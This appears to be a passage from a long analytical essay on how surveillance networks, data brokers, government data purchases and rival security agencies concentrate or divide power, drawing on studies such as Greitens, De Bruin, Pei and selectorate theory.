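The ruling rightly looks at what customers do with a score. An employer that can hire someone the tool has rejected, without penalty, still has the final authority. A supplier amounts to a single organisation, in the matter it scores, when its customers routinely follow the score and cannot easily overrule or replace it. By this test, the American card companies had no authority of their own over the sanctioned judges, while RealPage's landlords kept at least some over their rents. The pymetrics employers are harder to place. They chose which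 employees the models were trained on and could ignore the results, but with thousands of applicants they seldom had reason to look at those the models had rejected.

A supplier in that position could also exclude a chosen person by changing one score, and its customers might never notice. The building firms needed a card index and a telephone to do the same. There is no evidence that Workday or pymetrics has deliberately excluded anyone this way, but an accidental exclusion can be worse for the victim than a deliberate one, because the employer may blame the software and the supplier may blame the employer, whereas a single organisation has somebody who can reverse the decision.

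## How separate surveillance systems combine

No single British building firm had seen enough of a worker to know his history, so the firms pooled what they knew, and they had to set up an office to do it. Unrelated organisations can now pool what they know about a person without an office or a plan, because each sells or passes on its records for its own reasons.

In *The surveillant assemblage*, the sociologists Haggerty and Ericson (2000) argued that Orwell's Big Brother and the panopticon had dominated thinking about surveillance. The panopticon was Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could see into every cell, and the philosopher Michel Foucault used it as a model of modern discipline. Both images have a single observer at the centre. Haggerty and Ericson instead described how systems that different organisations had built for different purposes, such as loyalty cards,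 bank records and road cameras, were starting to connect. Linking them produces a "data double", a profile that others consult and act on in place of the person.

The word *assemblage* comes from the philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari. A surveillance assemblage has no headquarters, so closing one office or banning one technology does not end it. It also covers people who used to escape routine observation, including the rich.

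This convincingly explains how surveillance spreads. But even unplanned links between systems can leave one buyer with all the data, and anyone that buyer can arrest is in much the same position as Big Brother's subjects.

### From an app to an agency

A woman checks the weather on her phone every morning, and the app reads her location to give her a forecast. The app may also contain a software development kit (a package of another company's code) that sends her location to that company.

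The app then sends a request to an auction, where advertisers bid in a fraction of a second to show her an advertisement. The request can include her location, the name of the app and her phone's advertising identifier, a code that lets advertisers recognise the phone again. All the bidders receive these details, including those who lose.

A data broker, a firm that trades in records about people, can therefore collect data from auctions it does not want to win. In December 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer law, accused the broker Mobilewalla of keeping data from auctions it had lost. Brokers add records from shops, public registers and other brokers, then sell the result to advertisers, each other or government contractors. *CBP Tapped Into the Online Advertising Ecosystem To Track Peoples’ Movements* (Cox, 2026) describes an internal document showing that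 the US border agency bought such location data, which often comes from games, dating services and fitness trackers.

Nobody along this chain had to order surveillance of the woman. The app's owner wanted advertising money, the broker wanted something to sell, and the agency wanted records that it would have needed a warrant to demand from her phone company. The Supreme Court imposed that requirement in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which concerned long-term location records. Yet the same type of information about millions of Americans is openly for sale, as ODNI (2022) points out, and intelligence agencies' rules treat it as public. (ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates America's 18 intelligence agencies. A panel of its advisers wrote the report, which it declassified in June 2023.)

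### Matching records to a person

The easiest way to join two sets of records is through an identifier that appears in both, such as an email address or a device's advertising ID. Firms often scramble email addresses before they share them, but the usual method always turns a given address into the same string of characters, so the scrambled versions still match.

Location data can link records from separate systems even when they share no identifier. Brokers' location records usually don't include names, but police can buy tools that show where a phone spends its nights and its working hours, according to KIOS's *Your data is everywhere. The government is buying it without a warrant* (2026). If a phone spends its nights at a house with four residents and its weekdays at a school with 60 staff, its owner is probably the only person who lives at that house and works at that school.

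Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues measured how distinctive people's movements are in *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), using 15 months of phone records from 1.5 million people. Four points, each giving an approximate place and the hour, singled out 95% of them. Singling out a record does not reveal whose it is, but combining it with one other source may. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence reports that The New York Times obtained 50 billion location points from 12 million American phones and identified people within minutes. The newspaper tracked President Trump through the phone of someone in his Secret Service detail.

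### What five firms see together

Suppose that five firms each record 40% of a person's activities, and that whether one firm records an activity is independent of whether the others do. Each firm misses a given activity with probability 0.6, and all five miss it with probability 0.6⁵, or about 0.08. Together, the firms therefore record about 92% of the person's activities.

| Firms supplying data | Independent, all records matched | Independent, 70% of records matched | All firms record the same activities |
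|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 28% | 40% |
| 2 | 64% | 48% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 63% | 40% |
| 4 | 87% | 73% | 40% |
| 5 | 92% | 81% | 40% |

Leaving one firm does little for the person, since the other four still see 87%. She would have to avoid four of the five to bring the total below half. By contrast, a worker who leaves a bad employer escapes that employer's power. For the same reason, a buyer of data does not need every firm to cooperate. If one firm refuses to sell its customers' data, the buyer can still learn almost as much, whereas a single defector can ruin a price cartel.

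Real firms' records overlap more than those of the independent firms in the example, because many firms want the same valuable facts, such as what people buy and where they go. Five real firms would therefore see less than 92%. But overlap also makes records easier to match. If two firms both recorded a phone at the same clinic and then at the same petrol station, a buyer can tell that their records concern one person. The percentage also doesn't measure how much the records reveal, because one visit to a clinic may matter more than a hundred trips to the supermarket.

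### What governments buy and link

The panel's report gives a rare account of how an agency used the data it bought. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) paid another agency to buy phone locations from around the world. The DIA put the American ones in a separate database, which staff could search only with approval from the agency's lawyers, oversight office and leadership. They received approval five times in two and a half years. The restraint was considerable but self-imposed, and the agency told Congress that it did not think buying the data required a warrant. Baumohl (2023), in *ODNI Report on Intelligence Agencies’ Data Purchases Underscores Urgency of Reform*, stresses the panel's more awkward finding that the intelligence agencies did not know how much commercial data they were collecting or what they were doing with it.

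In September 2026 ODNI published its first report with statistics on these purchases. Federal police agencies publish nothing similar, as Sherman (2026) complains in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?*. FBI director Kash Patel told the Senate under oath in March 2026 that the bureau buys commercial data and has gained "valuable intelligence" from it. A spokesperson later said Patel had not stated that the bureau buys Americans' location data, according to FedScoop's *Privacy advocates sound alarm on ‘data broker loophole’ used by FBI*.

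At the same hearing, Senator Tom Cotton argued that the FBI should be able to buy any data that would help find a child molester if anyone else can buy it. He is right that a ban on government purchases would leave the data available to everyone else. But the FBI can use a person's address to send agents to their home, whereas a shoe company can only use it to advertise to them.

European governments also buy such data, according to Interface's study of intelligence services, *Data bought, rights ignored* (2026). The study cites an investigation by two German news organisations, which received 3.6 billion location points from a broker as a free sample. The data covered millions of people, including soldiers.

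Governments also join up records they already hold. In March 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to remove barriers to sharing unclassified data with one another. The immigration enforcement agency, ICE, then asked the tax authority for the addresses of 1.28 million people. The tax authority found matches for about 47,000 of them, fewer than 4%, and handed over those addresses in August. In November a federal judge suspended the arrangement because it probably broke the law on the secrecy of tax records. Poor matching and secrecy law therefore limited the sharing even within one government, and a single all-seeing organisation would not have faced either obstacle.

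### Data that companies and allies hand over

PRISM is a programme through which the National Security Agency (NSA) obtains messages from American internet companies. The Guardian and The Washington Post revealed it in June 2013, using documents that the contractor Edward Snowden had copied. The leaked slides listed nine providers, including Microsoft, Yahoo, Google, Facebook and Apple. An analyst picks a foreigner abroad and an identifier such as an email address, and the company must hand over the messages linked to it. The companies denied giving the NSA direct access to their servers, and an official review in 2014 also described the programme as working through specific demands to the companies.

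Yahoo fought the demands before a secret court. The government threatened it with a fine of 250,000 dollars a day, and Yahoo lost in 2008. A customer who then switched to Google would have avoided PRISM only until January 2009, when, according to the slides, the program began collecting data from Google too. The companies competed hard for users, but they all had to obey the American government, just as the card networks did when it sanctioned the judges in The Hague.

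The NSA runs PRISM under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. It may target only foreigners abroad, but it also collects what Americans write to them. The NSA stores the messages and lets the FBI and other agencies search them, as Techdirt explains. Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection continued because a court had already authorised it until March 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. The same court reportedly objected to search filters that let analysts reach Americans' messages without the approvals and records the law requires.

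The Five Eyes alliance has no such common superior. Its members are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and it grew out of an agreement on intercepted communications that Britain and the United States signed in 1946. Under that agreement, each side gives the other its intercepts, decoded messages and code-breaking methods unless the two agree to leave something out.

In practice the members hold back a good deal:

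- American agencies mark some reports as closed to all foreigners, allies included, and members share less from human spies than from intercepts.
- In 1985 the United States cut New Zealand off from much of its intelligence because New Zealand would not admit nuclear-armed ships.
- In 2016 Canada disclosed that its signals agency had stopped sharing some phone and internet records, having failed to disguise Canadians' details properly.
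- In autumn 2025, soon after the United States began its strikes on suspected drug boats in the Caribbean, Britain reportedly stopped passing on information about such boats because it thought the strikes were illegal.

Privacy campaigners worry more about what the members do share. Each country's law protects its own residents better than foreigners, so an ally may be free to collect data that the home agency may not. One of Snowden's documents shows that in 2007 Britain let the NSA keep and analyse Britons' phone numbers and email addresses that the NSA had swept up by accident. Members can therefore waive their own residents' protections for an ally, but the document doesn't show that they routinely ask allies to spy on those residents.

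### Competing suppliers and one buyer

China's government buys its facial recognition from private firms that compete for its business. Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman studied the effects in *AI-tocracy* (2023). They combined data on about three million government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019, AI firms' registered software, and more than 9,000 episodes of unrest reported in the news between 2014 and 2020.

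Local governments bought more facial recognition after unrest in their area. When the weather favoured protest, places that had already bought more of it had less unrest than others. The researchers used weather because it affects how much people protest and police cannot control it. Simply comparing places with more and less facial recognition would not have shown whether it reduced unrest, because police buy such systems where they expect trouble.

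The firms that won a government contract also gained, producing about 49% more software in the next two years than before. The increase included products for private customers, and the firms became more likely to export. Firms without contracts did not measurably suffer.

The weather method deals well with the problem that police buy cameras where they expect unrest. It is less effective at accounting for other differences between places, since a police force that buys cameras may also recruit more informers. The records of unrest come from the news, so some of the recorded fall in unrest could be a fall in reporting. The findings about firms do not depend on news reports and are probably more reliable.

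SenseTime, Megvii and their rivals do compete, but competition mostly benefits whoever can choose among the competitors, in this case the police. A protester cannot choose which company's software recognises his face, so the rivalry does not give him a way to avoid being recognised. It may well give the police better cameras at a lower price.

### Where the records do not join

China's government does not give every citizen a single score, although many people outside the country believe it does. In 2014 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan for a "social credit system" to be in place by 2020. The system that emerged was a mixture of court blacklists, regulators' files (mostly on companies), local experiments and commercial products. Vincent Brussee's book on the system, *Social Credit* (2023), is aptly subtitled *The Warring States of China's Emerging Data Empire*.

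The city of Rongcheng gave each resident 1,000 points, then added or deducted points for good or bad conduct. Other cities chose different rules or had no score, so a resident's points meant little elsewhere. Ant, the payments company linked to Alibaba, ran a separate score called Sesame Credit, which earned customers benefits such as renting a bicycle without a deposit.

China's central bank tried to pool the customer data held by rival companies. In 2015 it told eight firms, including Ant and an affiliate of its rival Tencent, to prepare to run personal credit agencies. It then refused to license any of them separately, partly because each wanted to keep its data to itself. In 2018 it licensed one joint agency, Baihang, in which all eight held shares. A year later, the Financial Times reported that Ant and Tencent were still refusing to give Baihang their customers' loan data. The data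 gave each company an advantage over the other, and even the Chinese state could not quickly make them share it.

The court blacklist worked far better. It lists people who have disobeyed a judgment, usually by not paying a debt, by their national identity number. Airlines and railways must refuse to sell them certain tickets. By June 2019 the authorities had blocked about 27 million air ticket purchases and six million high-speed rail ticket purchases. The blacklist needed far less information than a universal score would, but it used a common identifier and sellers had to enforce it.

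American agencies have similar trouble with incompatible records. In October 2026 ODNI asked companies for a platform that could recognise when differently written records refer to the same firm, which its analysts still spend time doing by hand, according to MeriTalk's *ODNI Seeks Industry Input on Economic Security Data Platform*. Offices also withhold information out of rivalry. Reuters reported in *US Intelligence Sharing Has Fractured Under Trump* that the CIA stopped co-writing assessments with ODNI's analysts in 2025 amid tension between the two, though it has since resumed co-writing some.

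The law can stop sales of personal data as well as searches. Techdirt reports that in June 2026 the Supreme Court voted eight to one to uphold the communications regulator's effort to fine AT&T and Verizon for selling access to customers' locations. That restrains phone companies, but not the weather app in the earlier example.

A wrong match between records can badly harm the person concerned, while a missed match usually benefits them. Large searches produce more wrong matches. Suppose an agency looks for 100 people among ten million, with a method that finds all of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest. It will flag about 10,000 innocent people, so 99% of its matches will be false. In 2025 Texas ran its voter roll of more than 18 million people through a federal system newly linked to Social Security records, and flagged 2,724 as possible non-citizens. In Travis County,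 officials found that about a quarter of those flagged had already proved their citizenship.

When governments share information about a person, there may be no one with the authority to correct a mistake in every copy. Canadian police told American agencies that Maher Arar, a Canadian engineer, was an Islamic extremist with suspected links to al-Qaeda. In 2002 the United States detained him as he changed planes in New York and sent him to Syria, where interrogators tortured him. A Canadian inquiry cleared him in 2006, and Canada apologised and paid him 10.5 million Canadian dollars. The United States still kept him on its watch list, because Canada could correct only its own records.

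### Doing more than watching

Firms that hold personal data can harm the people they watch even if no government buys the data and nobody can give the firms orders. In 2022 an American driver named Kenn Dahl found that his car insurance had gone up by 21%. The data broker LexisNexis had a file on him that listed 640 trips in his Chevrolet, with the times of sudden braking and acceleration, all supplied by the manufacturer, General Motors. The New York Times reported in 2024 that other insurers had also quoted him high prices. The insurers did not need an agreement or an enforcer, because each could set its own prices and read the same file.

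A network with no final buyer can therefore refuse people or charge them more wherever its members already have the power to do so. The member that acts does not have to be a company. In 2021 a Catholic news site used data from the dating app Grindr, obtained through a broker, to expose a senior priest at the American bishops' conference, and he resigned. His church had authority over him, although the app, the broker and the site had none.

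Such a network is much worse at pursuing aims that do not make its members money. Insurers will charge a reckless driver more because he costs them more, but they have no reason to punish a careful driver for his politics, and nobody can force them to. They also cannot arrest him, so any physical force has to come from someone else who obtains the data, possibly a private criminal. The man charged with murdering the Minnesota legislator Melissa Hortman and her husband in June 2025 had a notebook listing websites that sell home addresses, according to an FBI affidavit.

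A state can supply force on a much larger scale, and it can join the network long after others have built it. ICE stopped buying phone locations in 2023 after an official investigation and criticism from Congress. In 2025 it signed a contract with the surveillance company Penlink that includes a tool for tracking phones, according to a letter from lawmakers in Common Dreams' *Democratic Lawmakers Demand Probe Into DHS Warrantless Location Tracking*. Apps and brokers had kept collecting locations in the meantime, so ICE only had to start paying again.

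## Rival agencies inside one state

The acting head of the American tax authority resigned in April 2025, reportedly because she opposed giving taxpayers' addresses to the immigration agency, ICE. Her agency shared them anyway, until a federal judge, whom the president cannot replace, stopped it. The president can replace the head of either agency, so she could only resign.

Many governments look like a single organisation from outside but are full of officials who disagree with one another. These disagreements protect the public much less often than people might hope.

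### Madison's conditions

James Madison explained what protection requires in *Federalist 51* (1788), one of the essays that he and two others wrote in support of the proposed US Constitution. He did not count on officials being good. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition", he wrote, and he thought this would happen under three conditions:

- Officials in one branch should depend as little as possible on the other branches for their posts and pay. If the legislature could cut judges' salaries, Madison thought, their independence in everything else would be "merely nominal".
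- Each branch needs legal powers to resist the others. A president can veto a bill, for example, and a court can order a prisoner's release.
- Officials need a personal motive to use those powers. A senator who lets the president ignore the Senate becomes a less important person.

*Federalist No. 51* notes that the Constitution makes exceptions to the rule. For instance, presidents choose federal judges, but Madison expected judges with permanent posts to stop feeling dependent on whoever appointed them.

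Suppose three officials must agree before anyone goes to prison, and each would refuse a baseless case 30% of the time. If they decide independently, a baseless case succeeds with probability 0.7³, or 34%. Now suppose the ruler can dismiss any of them, so each refuses only 2% of the time. The case then succeeds 94% of the time, even though all three must still agree.

The motive is the least reliable of Madison's conditions, because officials who defend their own powers protect individuals only as a by-product. In 1942 President Roosevelt authorised the army to remove people of Japanese descent from the West Coast. Congress made it a crime to disobey, and in 1944 the Supreme Court upheld a man's conviction for staying in his home. The government interned about 120,000 people, most of them American citizens. Each branch could have obstructed the policy, but none had lost power to it, so none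 had that motive to resist.

Party loyalty weakens the motive further. The legal scholars Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued in *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006) that American politicians care more about their party than about their branch, so Congress mainly resists presidents of the other party.

### Dividing the police to prevent a coup

Dictators often divide their security forces too, but to protect themselves. Saddam Hussein had four main intelligence and security agencies in Iraq, as well as a Republican Guard, a Special Republican Guard and two other armed forces outside the regular army. An officer in one of these forces who plotted against him had to worry about all the others. This is *coup-proofing*, which means organising a state so that its own forces cannot easily overthrow its ruler.

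Sheena Greitens (2016), in *Dictators and their Secret Police*, argues that coup-proofing makes repression more violent. A ruler who mainly fears a coup creates agencies with overlapping jobs, lets nobody below him coordinate them, and staffs them from a narrow group he trusts. Greitens calls such forces fragmented and exclusive. A ruler who mainly fears a popular revolt needs a coordinated force with officers and informants from all parts of society. No ruler can have the best defence against both threats, so he has to choose, and usually does so soon after taking power.

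Fragmentation increases violence partly by dividing information among rival agencies, which hoard what they know, mislead the ruler and spend time spying on each other. Suppose somebody in a city of 10,000 is printing illegal leaflets, and three agencies each have one clue: the printer's district, trade or approximate age. Each clue fits one resident in ten, independently of the others. Together, the clues narrow the search to about ten people. If the agencies don't share their clues and each arrests everyone who fits its own, they will arrest about 2,710 people in total.

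An agency is unlikely to arrest a thousand people over some leaflets. It will probably pick a few dozen from its list, and the person who printed them may well escape. Fragmentation can therefore reduce the danger to the person the police are looking for while increasing it for everyone who resembles that person.

The agencies also compete for the ruler's favour through arrests and confessions, whereas employers who compete for workers have to offer the workers something. A security chief who reports no plots may look lazy beside a rival who claims to have broken up several. Exclusive recruitment makes the violence worse, because officers know less about groups they do not belong to and face less disapproval at home for hurting them.

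### How good is the evidence?

Greitens studied the Philippines under Ferdinand Marcos, Taiwan under the Kuomintang party, and South Korea under Park Chung-hee and Chun Doo-hwan. She also looked more briefly at Iraq, East Germany and Chile. She measured violence by how many people were killed or arrested, killings without trial, the regions affected, and whether the police arrested individuals or whole groups.

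Marcos fragmented his forces as he prepared to declare martial law in 1972, and recruited along educational, ethnic and family lines. *Coercive institutions and repression in the Philippines* describes how violence against the population then increased. In the 1950s, Taiwan's rulers instead put their agencies under one bureau, and violence there fell.

The evidence from Chile is less clear. The dictatorship there replaced competing agencies with a more unified system in 1977, and killings declined. But by then it had killed or exiled many of its opponents, and the United States was pressing it over the murder of Orlando Letelier in Washington.

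Greitens also calculated the number of inhabitants per member of the internal security staff. The table combines those figures with her classification of the regimes.

| Regime | Type | Inhabitants per member of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq under Saddam Hussein | Fragmented | 5,090 |
| Chile, early 1970s | Fragmented | 2,600 |
| Philippines, 1980s | Fragmented | 1,120 |
| East Germany | Unitary after 1953 | 166 |
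| Taiwan | Unitary after 1955 | 132 |

The regimes with a single agency had far more staff for their size. Perhaps they killed fewer people because they could watch more of them, and would have killed fewer even with two or three agencies. A handful of countries is too few to tell whether the staffing or the single agency explains the difference.

In *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 26* (Feaver, Brooks and colleagues, 2019), a discussion of Greitens's book, the political scientist Joseph Wright says he thinks she interprets similar facts differently in different countries. She treats seven intelligence agencies in Park's early years as a sign of inclusiveness, but treats the several that Marcos created in 1971 as a sign of fragmentation. With so few cases, reclassifying one or two could change the result.

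Risa Brooks, another reviewer, doubts that rulers face so stark a choice. Some communist governments in eastern Europe prevented coups with centralised forces that party officials watched closely. Greitens replies that rulers usually add such methods to fragmentation rather than replace fragmentation with them, though she admits that this is an intuition nobody yet has the data to test.

Stalin's Soviet Union is a hard case for Greitens's theory. A single agency, the NKVD, shot about 680,000 people in 1937 and 1938. For the agency's largest operation, Moscow initially set regional quotas totalling about 76,000 executions. Regional chiefs kept asking for more, and the final number was about 387,000. So officers within one agency can compete for favour just as rival agencies do. Greitens suggests that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union may be outliers among dictatorships, but they killed so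 many people that any estimate of the danger must include them.

Her claim that fragmented agencies are less selective about their targets seems well supported. Her claim that they kill more looks right when comparing some dictatorships with similar ambitions, but what a ruler wants to do with the police probably matters more than how he organises them.

### When the counterweight fights back

The political scientist Erica De Bruin studied whether rulers stop coups by *counterbalancing*, or setting up presidential guards, militarised police or other armed forces outside the army's command. She combined data on many countries' security forces with 16 case studies, according to Hamilton College's *De Bruin Publishes on Preventing Coups d’état*.

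In *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018), De Bruin found that coups against rulers with counterweights were less likely to succeed. But these rulers did not face fewer attempts, and creating a new force made an attempt more likely in the following year. Suppose a ruler faces a 10% chance of a coup attempt each year and half of attempts succeed, so his yearly risk of being overthrown is 5%. If a new guard cuts the success rate to 30%, the risk falls to 3%. But if the guard also angers the army enough to double the chance of an attempt in its first year, the risk that year is 6%.

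Counterweights seem to work mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist a coup, and much less by stopping the plotters from coordinating. This is bad for civilians, because the ruler's protection depends on one armed force being willing to shoot at another. De Bruin found that counterweights made coup attempts more likely to become civil wars, according to Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2021). She also says in Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic* that counterbalancing can create incentives to repress civilians.

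Rivalry between a state's agencies can lead to war, as it did in Sudan. President Omar al-Bashir built up a paramilitary force, the Rapid Support Forces, partly as a counterweight to the army. Its commander helped the army remove him in 2019, and in April 2023 the two forces went to war. The fighting drove more than ten million people from their homes. The two forces were parts of a single organisation while Bashir could command both, but without him they became rivals with no common superior.

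A reviewer for PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, agreed that counterbalancing does little to prevent coup attempts, but wanted to see whether the results on coup success would change with different measures.

### Nazi Germany

Franz Neumann, a lawyer who had fled Germany, argued in *Behemoth* (1942) that the Nazi party, the army, the civil service and big business each had their own powers and settled policy by bargaining. The title comes from Thomas Hobbes, who used the name for a land without a sovereign. If Neumann was right, the regime was close to a network of rivals. Many critics dismissed the book as crude Marxism because it called Nazism "totalitarian monopoly capitalism". *Rethinking Franz Neumann's route to Behemoth* argues that this dismissal misses the book's central point. Neumann's account of bargaining does not depend on his economics.

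The historian Hans Mommsen thought that disorder among Nazi offices helped to make the regime murderous. The offices had overlapping responsibilities, and each tried to outdo the others with harsher measures. Mommsen called this process "cumulative radicalisation" (*Cumulative radicalisation and progressive self-destruction as structural determinants of the Nazi dictatorship*, 2012). He described Hitler as a weak dictator who often avoided decisions and left his subordinates to fight over them. Ian Kershaw, whose *The Nazi State* groups interpretations of the regime into liberal, Marxist and structuralist ones, later described officials as "working towards the Führer". They guessed what Hitler would want and did it without waiting for an order.

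Other historians, such as Klaus Hildebrand and Eberhard Jäckel, give far more weight to Hitler's own aims and decisions. In their view, the rivalry below him affected how officials carried out policies, but he set the direction.

The murder of disabled people gives some support to both readings. In 1939 Hitler's private chancellery, which dealt with letters addressed to him, won control of the programme from the head of the Reich's health service. Hitler authorised the killing in a signed note, and the programme's staff gassed about 70,000 people. In August 1941, after Bishop Clemens von Galen had denounced the murders from his pulpit, Hitler ordered the gassing to stop. (Doctors and nurses went on killing patients by starvation and with drugs.)

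So two offices competed to run the programme, as Mommsen would expect, but Hitler could start it and call off its most visible part. He had final authority over it, even if he left much else undecided. The rivalry did not help the patients, because the offices were competing to carry out the killing.

### One large agency in East Germany

East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, had no serious domestic rival. By 1988 it had 91,015 full-time staff and 189,000 informants, according to the BStU, the office that kept its files. Erich Mielke ran it from 1957 until November 1989. The Stasi opened letters, bugged flats and broke into homes, and it also conducted the criminal investigations of the people it had been spying on.

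The Stasi could often act without arresting anyone. Its officers tried to break up opposition groups by spreading rumours about their members, setting friends against each other and arranging failures at work. A victim might lose a job and a marriage without learning that the state had helped cause either loss. The Stasi killed far fewer people than the Gestapo, but much of the difference must come from the two regimes' aims, because the East German leadership was not trying to exterminate anybody.

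Low violence also does not imply freedom. A person under the Stasi was less likely than a person in Saddam Hussein's Iraq to be killed for something a neighbour had done, but also less likely to get away with anything they did themselves.

### Many watchers in China

China's Communist Party spreads surveillance across many bodies but keeps control of it. The political scientist Minxin Pei calls this "distributed surveillance" in his book *The Sentinel State* (2024). In an interview with Kuo (2024), he explained that police stations, the two security ministries, universities, state firms and neighbourhood committees all take part. Party offices called political-legal committees coordinate them at every level of government. Pei says no other dictatorship has had anything like these committees.

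The arrangement needs remarkably few secret police. In *Piercing the Veil of Secrecy* (2024), Pei estimates that the political branch of the Ministry of Public Security has 60,000 to 100,000 officers, or one for every 14,000 to 23,000 people. The Stasi had one employee for every 165. (Such ratios are rough. Pei gives one KGB officer for every 595 Soviet citizens, while Greitens's figure for Soviet internal security is one for every 5,830, perhaps because they count different years or different staff.)

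Informants make up much of the difference. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (2024), Pei estimates that China has 9.8 to 15.4 million ordinary informants, or 0.7 to 1.1% of the population, not counting the more specialised informants whom the police recruit. The Stasi's informants were about 1.2% of East Germans, so the two countries may have had similar shares. Pei also estimates that China's two main watch lists contain 7.3 to 12.7 million people. He pieced these numbers together from local yearbooks, and the places that publish such details may not be typical.

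China's security agencies overlap, but they don't seem to obstruct each other much. The police watch most domestic dissidents, while the Ministry of State Security handles people with foreign contacts and does much of the spying on ethnic minorities. The police had been watching one activist before she travelled to Taiwan in 2011. When she returned, the ministry's provincial branch took over her case and assigned an agent to follow her, so the change of agency gave her no protection.

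In China, the police run a camera network called Skynet, and local political-legal committees are responsible for another called Sharp Eyes, which companies and housing estates help to pay for. The police have full access to both.

By Greitens's definition, China's system is therefore not very fragmented, despite its many bodies. Her theory predicts that such a system will repress selectively, and Pei describes roughly that in most of the country. In Xinjiang, however, the authorities began mass detentions of Uyghurs and other Muslims in 2017, and detained perhaps a million. A government with good information can pick out a few people, but it can still treat a whole population as suspects.

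Pei thinks the system works best when it has few people to watch. He says a slump that drove another 1% of the population into protest could overwhelm the system.

### Who can refuse

A division of labour gives each agency part of a job, while a check lets somebody stop the job. The way to tell them apart is by what happens when an official refuses to act against someone, rather than by how many agencies there are or how hostile they are to each other. If the ruler can replace the official or hand the case to another agency, the refusal only causes a delay. In China the party helps to choose the heads of local state security bureaus, so the bureaus fail Madison's first condition whatever their legal powers.

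It is also not enough for officials to be willing to refuse. In December 1933 a German court was still independent enough to acquit four of the five men accused of burning down the Reichstag, although Nazi leaders wanted them convicted. The police kept the four in custody anyway, and the government soon moved treason trials to a new court with more obedient judges. Three of the four were Bulgarian communists, who left Germany in February 1934 because the Soviet Union gave them citizenship and asked for them. The fourth, a German, stayed in custody.

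## How much freedom the powerful have

Kaczynski predicts in paragraph 163 that even the few people with real power will have very little freedom, though a ruler who can replace every official who refuses an order looks entirely free.

Powerful people face two limits. Their supporters may remove them, as generals remove a president or shareholders a chief executive. Their competitors may take customers, staff or territory from any organisation that stops competing effectively. The head of an organisation with no rivals has to worry only about supporters, while the head of one in a network of rivals has to worry about both. So the number of organisations could matter a great deal to the powerful, even if it made no difference to anyone else.

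### The price of support

In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith and colleagues explain how supporters limit a leader. Their selectorate theory assumes that leaders want to stay in office and must reward the people who keep them there, called the *winning coalition*. The *selectorate* is the larger group from which a leader can recruit those people, such as an officer corps or the members of a ruling party.

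Suppose a dictator has a revenue of 100 and needs ten supporters, each of whom will desert him if paid less than 6. He has to pay them 60 in total and can spend the other 40 on palaces, wars or hospitals as he pleases. If he needs fifteen supporters, he has to pay them 90 and has only 10 left to spend as he pleases.

The supporters settle for 6 because a challenger's promise is worth no more than that to them. Suppose that 17 people could do the supporters' jobs and a challenger needs ten of them. He could promise to share out the whole revenue, which is 10 each, but once in office he can pick any ten of the 17. Someone who helps him therefore has only a 59% chance of a place, so the promise is worth about 6. With a pool of 50 people it would be worth only 2, and the dictator could keep 80. In this simplified version, a leader who needs *W* supporters from a pool of *S* keeps a share 1 −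 *W*/*S* of the revenue. A dictator can therefore gain from rigged elections or a mass party, because they make his supporters easier to replace.

The theory is hard to test because nobody can directly observe the size of a winning coalition. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues estimated it from features of each country's institutions. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (2008) that Bueno de Mesquita's team had controlled for democracy in a way that biased the results, and that removing this bias weakened much of the support for the theory.

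Dictators have reason to fear the people around them. Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, counted 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power between 1946 and 2008 other than by natural death or a constitutional procedure. The cause was clear for 303 of them. Regime insiders removed 205 of these (68%), popular uprisings removed 32, and 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16. These irregular exits were about two-thirds of all exits, so insiders removed somewhat under half of all dictators.

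But a leader can also weaken his supporters' hold on him, as Svolik shows with a model in *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*. Each concession they make leaves them less able to refuse the next. Suppose that ten supporters receive 6 each and that a coup to protect their share has an 80% chance of success. If it fails, they lose everything, so a coup is worth 4.8 to each of them, and they will accept a cut to 5. If the leader then spends the savings on a loyal guard that lowers a coup's chances to 50%, a coup is worth only 3, and they will accept a cut to just over 3.

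Svolik calls a dictator whom allies can still threaten a contested autocrat, and one whom they can no longer threaten an established autocrat. He thinks few dictators become established, because their allies often overthrow them first. Allies seldom overthrow those who do. Stalin died of a stroke, a foreign army overthrew Saddam Hussein, and a popular uprising overthrew Muammar Gaddafi.

Timing can help a leader escape constraint by rivals. Sudduth argues in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* that dictators purge rivals when the rivals are temporarily too weak to stage a coup, for instance just after a successful one, rather than when a coup seems most likely. Ahmed Hassan al-Bakr took power in Iraq in July 1968 with the help of two senior officers and got rid of both within two weeks.

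### What changes when a leader dies

If limits on leaders are tight, replacing one leader with another should change little, because the successor will face the same pressures. Jones and Olken (2005) tested this on economic growth in *Do Leaders Matter?*, using 57 leaders who died in office of natural causes or accidents between 1945 and 2000. They chose these deaths because the state of the economy had not determined their timing, whereas a slump may cause other changes of leader.

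For each death, Jones and Olken compared average growth in the five years before with the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. The changes were larger than usual for those countries, and their size implies that a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points to growth each year. As a check, the researchers repeated the test as if the deaths had happened five or six years earlier, and the effect disappeared.

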